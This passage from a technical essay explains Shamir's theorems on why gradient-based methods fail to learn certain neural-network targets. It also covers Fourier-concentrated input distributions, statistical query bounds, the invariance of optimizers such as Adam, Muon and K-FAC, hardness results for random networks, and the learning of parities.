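which is an ordinary inner product of gφ and hφ. The Fourier transform preserves inner products, so it is possible to compute the same number from the transforms of gφ and hφ.

Let ‖φ̂‖² be the integral of |φ̂(ξ)|² over all ξ. A density φ² is ε(r) Fourier-concentrated if, for every radius r, the integral over ‖ξ‖ ≥ r is at most ε(r)²‖φ̂‖². So ε(r) bounds how much of the spectrum lies at distance r or more from the origin, and the theorem is useful when ε(r) falls quickly as r grows.

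For a Gaussian input distribution, φ̂ is also a Gaussian function. Shamir gives ε(r) = exp(−Ω(λr²)), where Ω hides a constant factor and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction where the inputs vary least. If λ is small, the spectrum spreads far out in that direction. Requiring a natural input distribution to be non-degenerate prevents this.

The formula doesn't show explicitly how ε(r) depends on the dimension. For the standard Gaussian, |φ̂|² is proportional to a Gaussian density with standard deviation 1/(4π) ≈ 0.08 in each coordinate. In d dimensions, most of its mass lies at a distance of about √d/(4π) from the origin, so ε(r) stays close to 1 until r exceeds that distance. For d = 100, the distance is about 0.8. Nearly all of the mass lies beyond r = 0.5, but at r = 2, ε(r) is below 10⁻³⁷.

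The condition also holds for many non-Gaussian distributions. If φ and all its derivatives decay faster than any power of the distance, then ε(r) falls faster than any power of r. The theorem also covers mixtures of infinitely many Fourier-concentrated densities, so the inputs can form any number of smooth clusters. But for the uniform distribution on an interval, ε(r) falls only like 1/√r, which is too slow for the theorem to give a bound.

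### The theorem

Suppose the learner trains a predictor f(v, x) with weights v, and let

F(v) = E[(f(v, x) − ψ(w*·x))²]

be the population loss for the target with vector w*. The function ψ has period 1 and values between −1 and 1. It must also have bounded variation, which means that its total rise and fall over one period is finite. This allows jumps, so square waves and sawtooths qualify. Draw w* uniformly from all vectors of length 2r. Theorem 7 in the journal version of Shamir's paper states that for any fixed v, if d ≥ c₁,

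E‖∇F(v) − E[∇F(v)]‖² ≤ c₂G·(exp(−c₃d) + ε(r) + ε(2r) + ε(3r) + …).

The expectations on the left are over the random choice of w*. E[∇F(v)] is the average gradient over all these targets, which contains no information about which one the learner faces. The left-hand side is therefore the variance of the gradient across targets, and it measures how much the gradient reveals about w*. The other symbols have the following meanings:

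- G is an upper bound on the expected squared length of ∇f, the vector of derivatives of the predictor's output with respect to its weights. It is large if small changes in the weights change the output a lot.
- The term exp(−c₃d) comes from the number of very different directions that w* could have.
- The sum of the ε terms accounts for the part of the input distribution's spectrum that lies far from the origin.
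- c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants that do not depend on the problem. The proof gives c₁ = 40 and c₃ = 1/20, and c₂ = 40 once one includes the factor 2 from differentiating the square.

For example, if the inputs are standard Gaussian with d = 1,000 and ‖w*‖ = 10, then r = 5. The ε terms add up to less than 10⁻¹⁷⁰, and exp(−50) is about 2·10⁻²², so the variance is at most about 8·10⁻²¹·G. If the predictor has a million weights and each derivative is around 1, then G is about a million. The gradients for different targets typically differ from their average by less than 10⁻⁷, measured over all million coordinates together. For d = 100 the bound is weak, because exp(−5) is about 0.007. The 1/20 in the exponent comes from a rough counting step, so the true variance may be far smaller.

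The theorem assumes almost nothing about the predictor f, which can be a deep network, a network much larger than the target, or a single cosine of the same form as the target. The bound depends on f only through G, so a better architecture cannot solve the problem unless it makes the derivatives enormous.

The theorem, however, applies only when v is fixed before w* is drawn. For every target, the gradient is still informative at some weights, such as those near w* in the cosine example. But these weights are different for each target, and the gradients elsewhere give the learner almost no help in finding them. In the 2016 version of his paper, Shamir notes that the loss is also nearly independent of w*, so comparing losses at different points would not help either.

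Whether such a weak signal makes training fail depends on the errors in the learner's gradient estimates, which Shamir treats in a separate theorem. The result also does not rule out methods that work without gradients. Song, Zadik and Bruna use a lattice algorithm to recover a hidden cosine from d + 1 noiseless examples.

### How long w* has to be

With standard Gaussian inputs, the ε terms are small only if r is larger than about √d/(4π), so w* must be longer than about √d/(2π). This length is not extreme, since a vector whose entries are all around 1 has length √d, but it makes the target oscillate many times over the range of typical inputs. Other hardness results for periodic targets use similar lengths. For example, Barzilai and Shamir find exponentially small gradients for the target sin(u·x) once ‖u‖ reaches √d, which corresponds to ‖w*‖ = √d/(2π) in Shamir's notation.

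For cosines, some of this requirement seems to come from the method of proof. If w and w* are perpendicular unit vectors, then w·x and w*·x are independent Gaussian variables, and the expected product of the two cosines is exp(−2π²)² ≈ 7·10⁻¹⁸ in any dimension. In high dimension, nearly all pairs of random directions are close to perpendicular, so cosines with vectors much shorter than √d can also be very hard to tell apart.

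### Why the gradient barely depends on w*

The gradient of the square loss depends on the target h only through E[h∇f], so we can consider one weight at a time. Let g(x) be the derivative of the predictor's output f(x) with respect to that weight. The proof must show that E[g(x)ψ(w*·x)] hardly changes when w* does.

The first step is to find the spectrum of the target. A function with period 1 is a sum of waves with whole-number frequencies,

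ψ(t) = Σ a_z exp(2πizt),

where z runs over all integers and the squares |a_z|² add up to at most 1. Multiplying φ by a wave exp(2πiz w*·x) shifts its Fourier transform by zw*. The transform of ψ(w*·x)φ(x) is therefore

Σ a_z φ̂(ξ − zw*).

This is a row of copies of φ̂, centred at 0, ±w*, ±2w* and so on. The cosine has only two copies, at w* and −w*, each with weight ½. These copies produced the two wells in the closed form.

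The copy at the origin has weight a₀, the mean of ψ over one period. It is the same for every w*, so it adds nothing to the variance, and all the information about the direction of w* is in the other copies. Neighbouring centres are 2r apart, and by Fourier concentration most of each copy lies within r of its centre. So nearly all of the informative part of the target's spectrum lies in balls of radius r around the non-zero multiples of w*. We call the union of these balls the region of w*.

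Next, Shamir chooses a large set of vectors of length 2r such that the lines through any two of them meet at an angle of at least 60°. Their regions do not overlap. To see this, take two vectors w and w′ from the set and non-zero integers z and z′. The angle condition means that |w·w′| ≤ 2r², so

‖zw − z′w′‖² ≥ 4r²(z² + z′² − |zz′|) ≥ 4r²|zz′| ≥ 4r².

The centres are therefore at least 2r apart, so balls of radius r around them can touch but not overlap. In the plane, at most three lines can be this far apart in angle. In d dimensions, at least exp(d/20) lines can be this far apart if d ≥ 40, because two random directions in high dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. For d = 1,000, this is about 5·10²¹ lines.

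The function gφ does not depend on the target, and the square of its transform integrates to E[g²]. The regions do not overlap, so their shares of this integral add up to at most E[g²]. With at least exp(d/20) regions, the average share is at most E[g²]·exp(−d/20). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a region's squared contribution to E[g(x)ψ(w*·x)] is at most a constant times that region's share. So any given g can be noticeably correlated with only a tiny fraction of the targets.

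The copies of φ̂ also have tails outside their balls, and the tails of different copies can overlap. If two centres are n steps apart, their distance is 2nr, so every point is at least nr away from one of them. The overlap of the two copies is therefore at most 2ε(nr). Adding these bounds over all pairs gives the sum ε(r) + ε(2r) + … in the theorem.

This argument bounds the average over a finite set of vectors, while w* in the theorem can point in any direction. Shamir therefore rotates the whole set at random, which gives each vector a uniformly random direction. The bound holds for every rotation, so it also holds on average over rotations. Summing over all the weights replaces E[g²] by G. For a mixture of densities, the gradient is a weighted average of the components' gradients. Its variance is at most the weighted average of their variances, so the bound also holds for the mixture.

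### Parities with blurred frequencies

The proof follows the same pattern as the one for parities, whose squared correlations with any function g average only E[g²]/2ᵈ. On bit strings, the parities take the place of the waves, so each parity's spectrum is a single point that no other parity shares. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* shows that, for any finite class of mutually orthogonal targets and the square loss with a factor of ½ in front, the variance of the gradient is at most G divided by the number of targets.

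With real-valued inputs, periodic targets are only approximately orthogonal. The input distribution blurs each point of the spectrum into a copy of φ̂, and two vectors w* that are close together give similar targets. Shamir therefore needs to use well-separated vectors and bound the tails of φ̂. This reduces the number of distinguishable targets, at least in the proof, from 2ᵈ to about exp(d/20), which is still exponential.

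Parities are also periodic targets with long vectors. A parity over d/2 positions can be written as cos(2πw·x), where w has length √(d/8). This is of order √d, as in the Gaussian case.

Parities remain hard to learn under smooth input distributions, so the difficulty does not come from the discreteness of bit strings. Shamir's proof relies on this smoothness, which keeps the copies of φ̂ narrow and the spectra of different targets apart.

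### A statistical query version

Theorem 7 applies only to gradients of the square loss. In the 2016 version, Shamir suggested extending it to arbitrary statistical queries. Song, Vempala and colleagues (2017) proved such a result for similar targets in *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*.

The input coordinates are independent draws from a log-concave distribution with variance 1. A density is log-concave if its logarithm is a concave function, which implies that it has a single peak and tails that fall at least exponentially. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on an interval are both log-concave. The target adds up a hidden subset S of the coordinates and applies a wave-shaped function to the sum. In Shamir's notation, w* is proportional to the vector with ones at the coordinates in S and zeros elsewhere.

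The wave consists of identical bumps at a distance of 4/s from each other, where s controls how sharp they are. Four ReLU neurons and a constant make one bump:

[1 + st]₊ − [st]₊ + [1 − st]₊ − [−st]₊ − 1.

This function equals 1 at t = 0, falls linearly to 0 at t = ±1/s, and stays at 0 beyond that. A truly periodic function would need infinitely many bumps, but the sum of the coordinates in S rarely exceeds a few times √d, so about s√d bumps, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to make the target periodic over that range. A small network with one hidden layer computes this target exactly on all inputs.

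The theorem uses an oracle that answers each query about as accurately as an average over t random examples, where t is of order s²d. Any SQ algorithm using this oracle needs 2^(Ω(d))/(λs²) queries to get its error 1/√t below that of the best constant prediction, where λ limits how sharply the queries may change with their inputs.

The proof compares the targets for two sets S and T, each containing half of the coordinates, that differ in many places. Once the sum of the coordinates that S and T share is fixed, the remaining parts of the two sums are independent, so the targets can be correlated only if the shared part affects their averages. The shared part shifts the wave, which has a period of 4/s. This shift hardly changes the average if the remaining sum spreads over many periods, and its spread is of order √d. The average changes by at most order 1/(s√d), so the covariance of the two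 targets is at most order 1/(s²d).

This covariance is much larger than the exponentially small terms that Shamir obtains for Gaussian inputs, which is why the oracle's answers must have a fairly large error. The theorem does not cover methods that average over many more than s²d examples at each step. For any given polynomial number of examples, a larger s restores the lower bound, but the target network then needs proportionally more neurons. Song, Vempala and colleagues had also considered networks that approximate parities, but rejected them because approximating a discrete function with a continuous one gives a much weaker bound on the tolerance.

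Neither theorem implies the other. The SQ version covers any loss function and any way of processing the query answers, and it still holds after small changes to the first-layer weights. It also applies to uniform inputs, for which Shamir's bound is useless. But it requires a log-concave input distribution that doesn't change when one reorders the coordinates or flips their signs, though the coordinates don't have to be independent. Shamir's Theorem 7 requires neither log-concavity nor this symmetry. For example, it covers a mixture of two well-separated Gaussians, which has two peaks and so is not log-concave.

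Song, Vempala and colleagues also tested their prediction that learning becomes hard once s√d passes some threshold. They trained networks with one, two or four hidden layers on 50,000 examples in 50, 100 and 200 dimensions, and kept the best result over several learning rates and batch sizes. SGD stopped doing better than a constant prediction at s√d ≈ 5, where the period of the wave is about 0.8√d. If S contains half of the coordinates, their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.7√d, so the target completes a little less than one period per standard deviation. In Shamir's notation this is a vector w* of length about 0.9, far shorter than Theorem 7 requires for large d. However, the training set had a fixed size, so a shortage of data, as well as flat gradients, may have contributed to these failures.

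## Why are there two theorems instead of one?

Shamir's theorems differ in what they fix before the learning algorithm is chosen. Theorem 5 fixes the target and lets an adversary pick the input distribution. Theorem 7 fixes the input distribution and draws the direction of w* at random. Theorem 10 uses Theorem 7's bound on gradients to prove a result about the output of training. Each row of the table lists the quantifiers in order from left to right and ends with the claim that the algorithm fails on the resulting target h and input distribution D.

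| Result | Fixed first | Algorithm | Chosen last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary worst-case hardness | nothing | every efficient algorithm | some h and some D |
| Theorem 5 | every h with linearly independent weight vectors | every efficient, linearly invariant algorithm | some D |
| Theorems 7 and 10 | every Fourier-concentrated D | every method that uses a limited number of approximate gradients | nearly all directions of w* |

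Each choice may depend on the choices to its left, so the hard inputs in Theorem 5 may depend on both the target and the algorithm. Strictly speaking, the fixed target is a sequence of targets, one for each dimension d, because "polynomial time" is meaningful only as d grows.

Whether learning is hard can depend on whether the inputs are chosen before or after the network. Daniely and Vardi show that learning is still hard when an adversary sees a randomly drawn network and then picks the inputs. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) proves a positive result for the reverse order. For any distribution on the sphere of radius √d that is fixed before the network is drawn, a polynomial-time algorithm learns random networks of constant depth to any constant error, if the hidden layers are wide enough. The algorithm can be SGD on a ReLU network. The polynomial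 is enormous, however. For a depth-2 ReLU network and an error of 0.1, the paper's general bound has an exponent in the millions.

### Why one theorem cannot fix both

A single theorem for both cases would have to show that every algorithm fails on a fixed natural target h and a fixed natural distribution D. No such pair exists, because an algorithm that returns h regardless of the data always succeeds. Shamir restricts the algorithm in Theorem 5 for the same reason.

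Restricting the algorithm to gradient descent doesn't solve the problem, because training could start at weights that already compute h, where the gradient is zero and the predictor stays correct. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) also cite earlier work in which SGD learns any parity because the network and its starting weights are contrived to make training carry out Gaussian elimination.

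A combined theorem therefore has to average over many targets, as Theorem 7 does, or restrict the algorithm so that it cannot favour one target, as Theorem 5 does. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, connect the two approaches. Let G be a group of transformations of the inputs, such as the rotations, and suppose that transforming the training inputs by any g in G merely transforms the learned predictor in the same way. If G also leaves the input distribution unchanged, an algorithm that learns h must learn h(g(x)) for every g in G. Hardness for the whole family then implies hardness for the single function h. To measure how diverse the family is, they use

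sup_q E_g[(E_x[h(g(x))·q(x)])²],

where q ranges over all functions with E[q²] = 1. If this number is tiny, no single function correlates with more than a small part of the family, and gradient descent with noisy gradients cannot learn h efficiently.

The argument also gives a version of Theorem 7 for a single target. Rotations leave a standard Gaussian distribution unchanged and can turn w* into any other vector of the same length, so an orthogonally invariant gradient method does equally well for all of these vectors. Since it fails for nearly all of them, it fails for every one, including those that give simple targets such as cos(20πx₁).

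The same approach does not work for Theorem 5. Rotations preserve the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them, so they cannot always turn one generic set of weight vectors into another. The proof therefore needs all invertible linear maps. Only the distribution in which every input is zero stays the same under all of these maps, since even doubling the inputs changes any other distribution. Turning one target into another thus changes the input distribution too, so the proof cannot fix that distribution in advance.

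Researchers have proved hardness for other fixed pairs of target and input distribution by restricting the algorithm, but the targets are far from generic networks. Shoshani and Shamir proved it for any fixed parity over more than about log d positions, with uniformly random bit strings as inputs. Abbe and Boix-Adserà proved it for the sum of d random signs modulo 8 with noisy labels, under a cryptographic assumption and without whitening.

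### Which algorithms fail, and how badly

Theorem 5 assumes that refuting random K-SAT formulas is computationally hard. If P equalled NP, that assumption would be false and the proof would no longer work. Theorem 7 would still hold, because it relies on the gradients containing little information, and Shamir's definition of a gradient-based method already allows unlimited computation between one gradient and the next. The learner in Theorem 5 has only polynomial time, but it sees every individual example.

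The two classes of algorithms partly overlap. Plain gradient descent falls under Theorem 7 but not Theorem 5, because it is not linearly invariant. Newton's method falls under Theorem 5 but not Theorem 7, because it uses second derivatives, which Shamir's gradient oracle does not supply. Gradient descent on whitened data falls under Theorem 5, and also under Theorem 7 when the inputs are standard Gaussian and data is plentiful, since whitening then does little more than rotate and rescale the inputs.

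Theorem 7 cannot extend to all efficient algorithms when the labels are exact. The lattice algorithm of Song, Zadik and Bruna learns a hidden cosine even when the labels have errors of up to about exp(−d³), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. For larger errors, of size 1/d^C for any constant C > 0, they prove that every polynomial-time algorithm fails once w* is at least 2√d long, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers.

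The theorems also define failure differently. In Theorem 5, failure means that the algorithm does not reach every error level ε in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. An algorithm that quickly reached an error of 0.01 and then got stuck would meet this definition. But both intersections of halfspaces and Shamir's targets are hard to learn even slightly better than chance.

On the hard inputs every label is 0 or 1, so a predictor that always outputs ½ has a squared error of ¼. Suppose an algorithm could guarantee an error of at most ¼ − γ, where γ is at least 1 over some polynomial in d, and clip its predictor f to the range from 0 to 1. Now guess the label 1 with probability f(x), and 0 otherwise. The guess is correct with probability

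½ + 2E[(f − ½)(h − ½)] ≥ ½ + γ,

where the inequality follows from expanding the squared error around ½. Under the K-SAT assumption, no efficient algorithm has even this small an advantage on every distribution. So for every efficient, linearly invariant algorithm there are inputs on which it does hardly better than a constant.

In Theorem 10, failure means that the algorithm's output has the same distribution for nearly all w*. This prevents learning only if the targets differ. A constant function ψ satisfies the theorem's conditions but is trivial to learn. For the cosine, the failure is almost complete, because the main lemma behind Theorem 7 also bounds the correlation between the target and any fixed predictor. With standard Gaussian inputs, d = 1,000 and ‖w*‖ = 10, the lemma implies that no fixed predictor has an average loss, over all directions of w*, more than about 2·10⁻²¹ below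 ½, the loss of always predicting zero.

### How artificial are the hard inputs?

The hard inputs in the proof of Theorem 5 are the points Mx, where x is a bit string and M is the matrix that relates the fixed target to another target in the hard class. These points are corners of a skewed, stretched box, so their distribution has no density, let alone a smooth one. Their length can be as large as O(d√(dn))/min{1, s}. For example, if the weight matrix consists of ten random vectors of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, its smallest singular value s is about 0.9. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound is about 110,000, while a standard Gaussian vector in 1,000 dimensions has a length of about 32.

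Hardness does not require such long inputs. Daniely and Vardi prove it with inputs of length at most d^ε/σ when the weights are Gaussian with variance σ², where ε can be any small positive constant. If the weight vectors have length about 1, σ is about 1/√d, and the hard inputs are at most about d^ε times as long as a typical standard Gaussian vector. Discrete inputs are not enough for hardness, since the positive result for random networks covers discrete distributions on the sphere.

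The most artificial feature is that the inputs depend on the target's weights. M is a function of W*, so whoever constructs the hard distribution must know the network that will label the data. In real data, the same processes may well shape both inputs and labels, but the connection is much looser than the exact match in the proof.

### How artificial are the hard targets?

The hard targets in Theorem 7 need no such match, because nearly every direction of w* works. These targets are unusual because they oscillate very fast. With standard Gaussian inputs and ‖w*‖ = 2r, about 12r periods of the wave fall within three standard deviations of zero. A network needs about 24r ReLU neurons to compute a triangle wave over that range, or about 240 for r = 10.

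At r = 10, moving an input by 0.025 in the direction of w* can change the target from 1 to −1. In 1,000 dimensions, that distance is less than a thousandth of the input's typical length.

The networks can still be small compared with the dimension. At r = √d/(4π), where Theorem 7 starts to be useful for Gaussian inputs, the triangle wave needs about 2√d neurons, or about 60 for d = 1,000. The hard-to-learn networks of Song, Vempala and colleagues also have fewer hidden neurons than input dimensions.

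But their weights are far from generic. All the neurons in the triangle-wave network can have the same weight vector w*, with evenly spaced offsets and output weights that alternate between 8 and −8. Theorem 5 requires linearly independent weight vectors, so it does not apply to such a network.

A target with a hidden direction can still be easy to learn. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) cites polynomial-time algorithms that learn a single ReLU neuron, [w*·x]₊, under any input distribution. The difficulty in Theorem 7 comes from replacing the ReLU with a rapidly oscillating wave.

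### What Shamir concluded

Shamir concluded that explaining the practical success of gradient methods would require a "careful combination of assumptions on both the input distribution and the target function". He added that even partially distribution-free guarantees, which are common for convex learning problems, may be difficult to obtain for neural networks. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* reaches a similar conclusion from later hardness results that cover all efficient algorithms. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* argues that an explanation of successful training that applies to every target must be incomplete, since some targets are hard.

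The two theorems rule out some simple explanations. If the K-SAT assumption holds, linearly independent weight vectors alone do not guarantee that gradient descent on whitened data succeeds. Smooth inputs alone do not guarantee that methods based on approximate gradients learn every small ReLU network. Only the result about inputs applies to plain gradient descent, so Theorem 5 leaves open whether a natural target would be enough for it to succeed.

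The theorems also don't show that every successful explanation must involve both the target and the input distribution. The single ReLU neuron is a counterexample, since an assumption about the target alone makes it learnable. Shamir's conclusion is more plausible for weaker assumptions, such as linear independence or Fourier concentration, that allow a large class of networks or input distributions.

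The theorems also don't show whether learning is easy or hard when both the target and the inputs are natural. The hard inputs in Theorem 5 are not smooth, and the hard targets in Theorem 7 are not generic, so neither theorem applies to that case.

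## Can a fixed target be hard without the invariance assumption?

The main criticism of Theorem 5 is that it leaves out plain gradient descent, which is not linearly invariant. Shamir responds that whitening and approximations to it are common in practice. But the proof needs exact invariance, even under maps that stretch some directions far more than others, so this defence weakens as the approximation gets worse.

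### How close do common methods come to whitening?

Batch normalization rescales a layer's inputs during training. According to *Batch Normalization* (2015), full whitening would take too much computation, so the method normalizes each feature separately to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This removes differences in scale but not correlations. Two features with a correlation of 0.9 keep that correlation, whereas whitening would reduce it to zero.

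AdaGrad and Adam divide the gradient for each weight by a running measure of that gradient's past size, which only partly compensates for a change in the input's scale. In the earlier example of a linear predictor that takes one step from zero, doubling the input quadruples the prediction under plain gradient descent. The prediction only doubles under Adam, because the first step changes every weight by about η regardless of the gradient's size. Adam would have to divide by the square of the gradient's size to leave the prediction unchanged.

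Veprikov, Bolatov and colleagues (2025), in *Preconditioned Norms*, prove a general condition of this kind and test its effect. They trained a two-layer network on a standard mushroom data set, before and after multiplying each feature by a random factor. On the rescaled data, a common version of Adam ended with higher training loss and lower test accuracy. Adam-SANIA, a variant that leaves out the square root in Adam's formula, did equally well on both versions of the data.

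Adam lacks even the orthogonal invariance of plain gradient descent. *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) proves that Adam is invariant only to rotations and reflections that reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) gives an example where this matters, using a mixture of Gaussians in the plane. Gradient descent learns a straight boundary between the two classes, while Adam learns a bent one that is closer to the best possible. After the data were rotated by less than six degrees, Adam learned a straight boundary that was worse than gradient descent's. Shamir's argument needs an orthogonally invariant algorithm after whitening, so whitening the data first does not make Adam linearly invariant.

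Muon, a newer optimizer, is equivariant to rotations. It replaces a layer's gradient matrix with one that has the same singular vectors but singular values of 1. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) sorts nine optimizers by a rotation test. Those that pass include gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo, and those that fail include Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor. Singh rotates the inner dimension of a product of two weight matrices instead of the inputs, but the algebraic condition on a first-layer update is the same.

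Muon does not whiten its inputs, however. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (Du and Su, 2026) interprets Muon as an approximate Newton method that ignores the second-moment matrix of a layer's inputs. Ignoring this matrix would do no harm if it were a multiple of the identity, but Du and Su find that in practice it is far from that. Their version multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix, and it reached a target loss on a small language model in 6% fewer steps than Muon. Even this version is not linearly invariant, because doubling the inputs leaves its weight update unchanged and so doubles the change in the predictions.

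K-FAC, a practical approximate second-order method, has updates with the full invariance. *Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026) contrasts it with a related Muon-style method that is invariant only to rotations and overall scale. The table compares the update rules without the small constants that implementations add for stability. "Yes" means that the change of inputs does not affect the predictions on the data.

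| Method | Rotation | Rescaling each coordinate | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | yes | no | no |
| AdaGrad, Adam | no | no | no |
| Adam-SANIA | no | yes | no |
| Muon, Newton–Muon | yes | no | no |
| K-FAC | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient descent on whitened inputs | yes | yes | yes |

Shamir's defence therefore holds for explicit whitening and some second-order methods, which Du and Su describe as rare in training large networks, but not for the optimizers most people use.

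Whitening can also hurt when data is scarce, because it removes information that gradient descent could use. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, count how many numbers are enough to describe everything gradient descent can use about n training inputs in d dimensions. For n well above d, the count is nd − d(d − 1)/2 without whitening and (n − d)d with it. If d = 100, whitening 200 inputs reduces the count from 15,050 to 10,000, but whitening 10,000 inputs reduces it by only 0.5%. This loss of information does not explain Theorem 5, which allows the algorithm any polynomial number of examples.

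### Random weights and arbitrary algorithms

Daniely and Vardi removed the restriction on the algorithm and made the target random instead. Their targets are the same clipped sums of ReLU neurons as Shamir's. Each target has on the order of log² d neurons (about 48 for d = 1,000, ignoring the constant), and the proof extends to any number that grows faster than log d.

The weights come from a known distribution, and the adversary picks the inputs after seeing the weights. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 3/4 over the weights and its own random choices, its expected squared error is at most 1/10. Under the K-SAT assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds. The 1/10 threshold is not very demanding, since always predicting 1/2 gives an error of 1/4 on the hard inputs.

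The theorem covers most of the weight distributions that one might call natural:

- independent weights from a symmetric distribution with light tails, such as a Gaussian, a uniform distribution on [−r, r], or random signs ±r;
- independent weight vectors from a multivariate Gaussian with any non-degenerate covariance;
- independent weight vectors from the uniform distribution on a sphere.

Daniely and Vardi also prove a version for simple convolutional networks, in which every neuron applies the same random weights to a different block of the input.

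Daniely and Vardi's proof uses a change of coordinates, as Shamir's does. Multiplying the weight matrix W by M and every input x by (Mᵀ)⁻¹ leaves Wᵀx unchanged, so the labels stay correct. Shamir's matrix depended on the unknown target, so he needed linear invariance. Daniely and Vardi's learner draws M at random, independently of W, then transforms its examples and passes them to the algorithm. For this to work, MW must look like a randomly drawn weight matrix whatever W is.

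No choice of M achieves this for arbitrary W. Daniely and Vardi therefore first prove hardness for a special class, in which each neuron looks only at its own block of coordinates and all neurons apply the same pattern of weights +1 and −1. For example, take two neurons and four coordinates. The weight vectors are (w₁, w₂, 0, 0) and (0, 0, w₁, w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are unknown signs. Let M consist of four 2 × 2 diagonal blocks whose eight diagonal entries z₁, …, z₈ are independent Gaussians. The new weight vectors are

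(z₁w₁, z₂w₂, z₃w₁, z₄w₂) and (z₅w₁, z₆w₂, z₇w₁, z₈w₂).

Flipping the sign of a Gaussian variable does not change its distribution, so all eight weights are independent Gaussians whatever the signs are. An algorithm that learns random networks would therefore learn every network in the special class.

The same argument works for success probabilities far below 3/4. The learner chooses M, so it can repeat the procedure with new matrices and keep the predictor that does best on held-out examples. An efficient algorithm that succeeded on even 1% of random networks would contradict the K-SAT assumption.

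Daniely and Vardi also conclude that no generic property of the weights makes learning easy. Suppose that some property holds for at least 90% of random weight matrices, and that an algorithm learns every network with this property with probability at least 90%. The algorithm would then learn a random network with probability at least 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81, which the theorem rules out.

Daniely and Vardi's result covers all algorithms but does not show that each individual target is hard. Some exceptions are unavoidable, since an algorithm can be designed to learn one particular network. Plain gradient descent with a Gaussian start, however, performs equally well on a network and its rotations when the inputs are rotated too. Whether it learns a target under all input distributions therefore depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. Independent Gaussian weights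 make every rotation of a network equally likely. So if gradient descent fails on almost all random networks, then for almost all random draws of the lengths and angles, it fails on every network with those lengths and angles. Under the K-SAT assumption, a natural target is thus not enough for plain gradient descent to succeed either.

### A single target with uniform inputs

The adversary in these results still chooses the inputs after seeing the network. With parities, both the target and the input distribution can be fixed. The inputs are uniformly random bits, written as +1 and −1, and the parity over a set S is the product of the xᵢ with i in S. Statistical query bounds show that every algorithm in their scope fails on some parity, but they don't show that it fails on a particular one. In practice, gradient descent also fails on the most obvious choice, the full parity x₁x₂⋯x_d.

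Abbe and Boix-Adserà apply their symmetry argument to single parities. If a fully connected network's initial weights are independent and symmetrically distributed, reordering the inputs or flipping their signs does not change how well it learns. A network that can learn one parity over k of the d input positions can therefore learn any other. There are C(d, k) such parities, and they are mutually orthogonal, so the general theorem's measure of diversity is 1/C(d, k).

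The theorem concerns gradient descent with Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ at each step, where R limits the length of the predictor's gradient. The probability that T steps bring the loss more than ε below that of always predicting zero is at most

ηR√(TA)/(2τ) + A/ε, where A = 1/C(d, k).

For d = 100 and k = 50, A is about 10⁻²⁹. If ηR/τ = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the probability of success after a million steps is less than two in a billion.

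Abbe and Boix-Adserà's result for the sum of the d inputs modulo 8, with noisy labels, covers ordinary SGD, which adds no noise to the gradients. By symmetry, an algorithm that learns this sum must also learn it after someone has secretly flipped the signs of the inputs in some set T. The flips change the sum to

Σxᵢ − 2|T| + 4N (mod 8),

where N is the number of inputs in T that equal −1. The learner can compute Σxᵢ. If it also knows the size of T, the only unknown part is 4N modulo 8, which is 0 when N is even and 4 when N is odd. Predicting the sum is then the same as predicting the parity over T from noisy labels, and cryptographers assume that this takes more than polynomial time. The proof uses nothing about SGD except its running time and its symmetry under sign flips. Adam has the same symmetry, so the argument should apply to it too, unlike Theorem 5.

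The symmetry argument does not show that the full parity is hard, however. Reordering the inputs leaves x₁x₂⋯x_d unchanged, and flipping signs can only multiply it by −1. The family therefore contains one function up to sign, so A equals 1 and the bound is vacuous. Even a parity over 99 of 100 positions has a family of only 100 functions, up to sign.

Abbe and Boix-Adserà show that networks with a suitable activation function can do noticeably better than chance on the full parity if each starting weight is 0, +1 or −1 at random. These starting weights have all the symmetry that the argument requires. A proof that the full parity is hard therefore cannot rely on this symmetry alone, and has to use more specific facts about the network and its starting weights.

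### The full parity

Shoshani and Shamir found such a proof for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a Gaussian start. The predictor is

f(θ, x) = Σⱼ uⱼ[wⱼ·x + bⱼ]₊,

with n neurons, where θ lists all the weights. They use the correlation loss F(θ) = −E[f(θ, x)·p_S(x)], where p_S is the parity over S. A predictor that is always zero has a loss of 0, and the parity itself has a loss of −1. With |S| + 1 neurons, the network can reach this minimum.

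Training starts from Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ and adds fresh Gaussian noise with the same σ at each step. Theorem 2 of their paper requires d ≥ 30 and

|S| ≥ 72·max{ln(6ndσ), ln(5ndσ²(T + 1))}.

After T steps, the loss then satisfies

|F(θ)| < exp(−|S|/18)

with probability at least 1 − (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2)·exp(−|S|/18). For example, let the target be the full parity on 2,000 bits, with 2,001 neurons, σ = 0.01, η = 0.1 and a million steps. The final loss is within 10⁻⁴⁸ of zero, except with probability less than 10⁻⁴².

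The constants are too weak to explain failures on small problems. For |S| = 100, exp(−|S|/18) is about 0.004, and the theorem guarantees nothing after about 250 steps. Over a long run, the noise adds up to much more than the starting weights, but the result does not depend on heavy noise, because σ can be small as long as it is not exponentially small in |S|.

The proof rests on a fact about halfspaces. The derivative of the loss with respect to the i-th entry of wⱼ is

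−uⱼ·E[p_S(x)·xᵢ·1{wⱼ·x + bⱼ > 0}],

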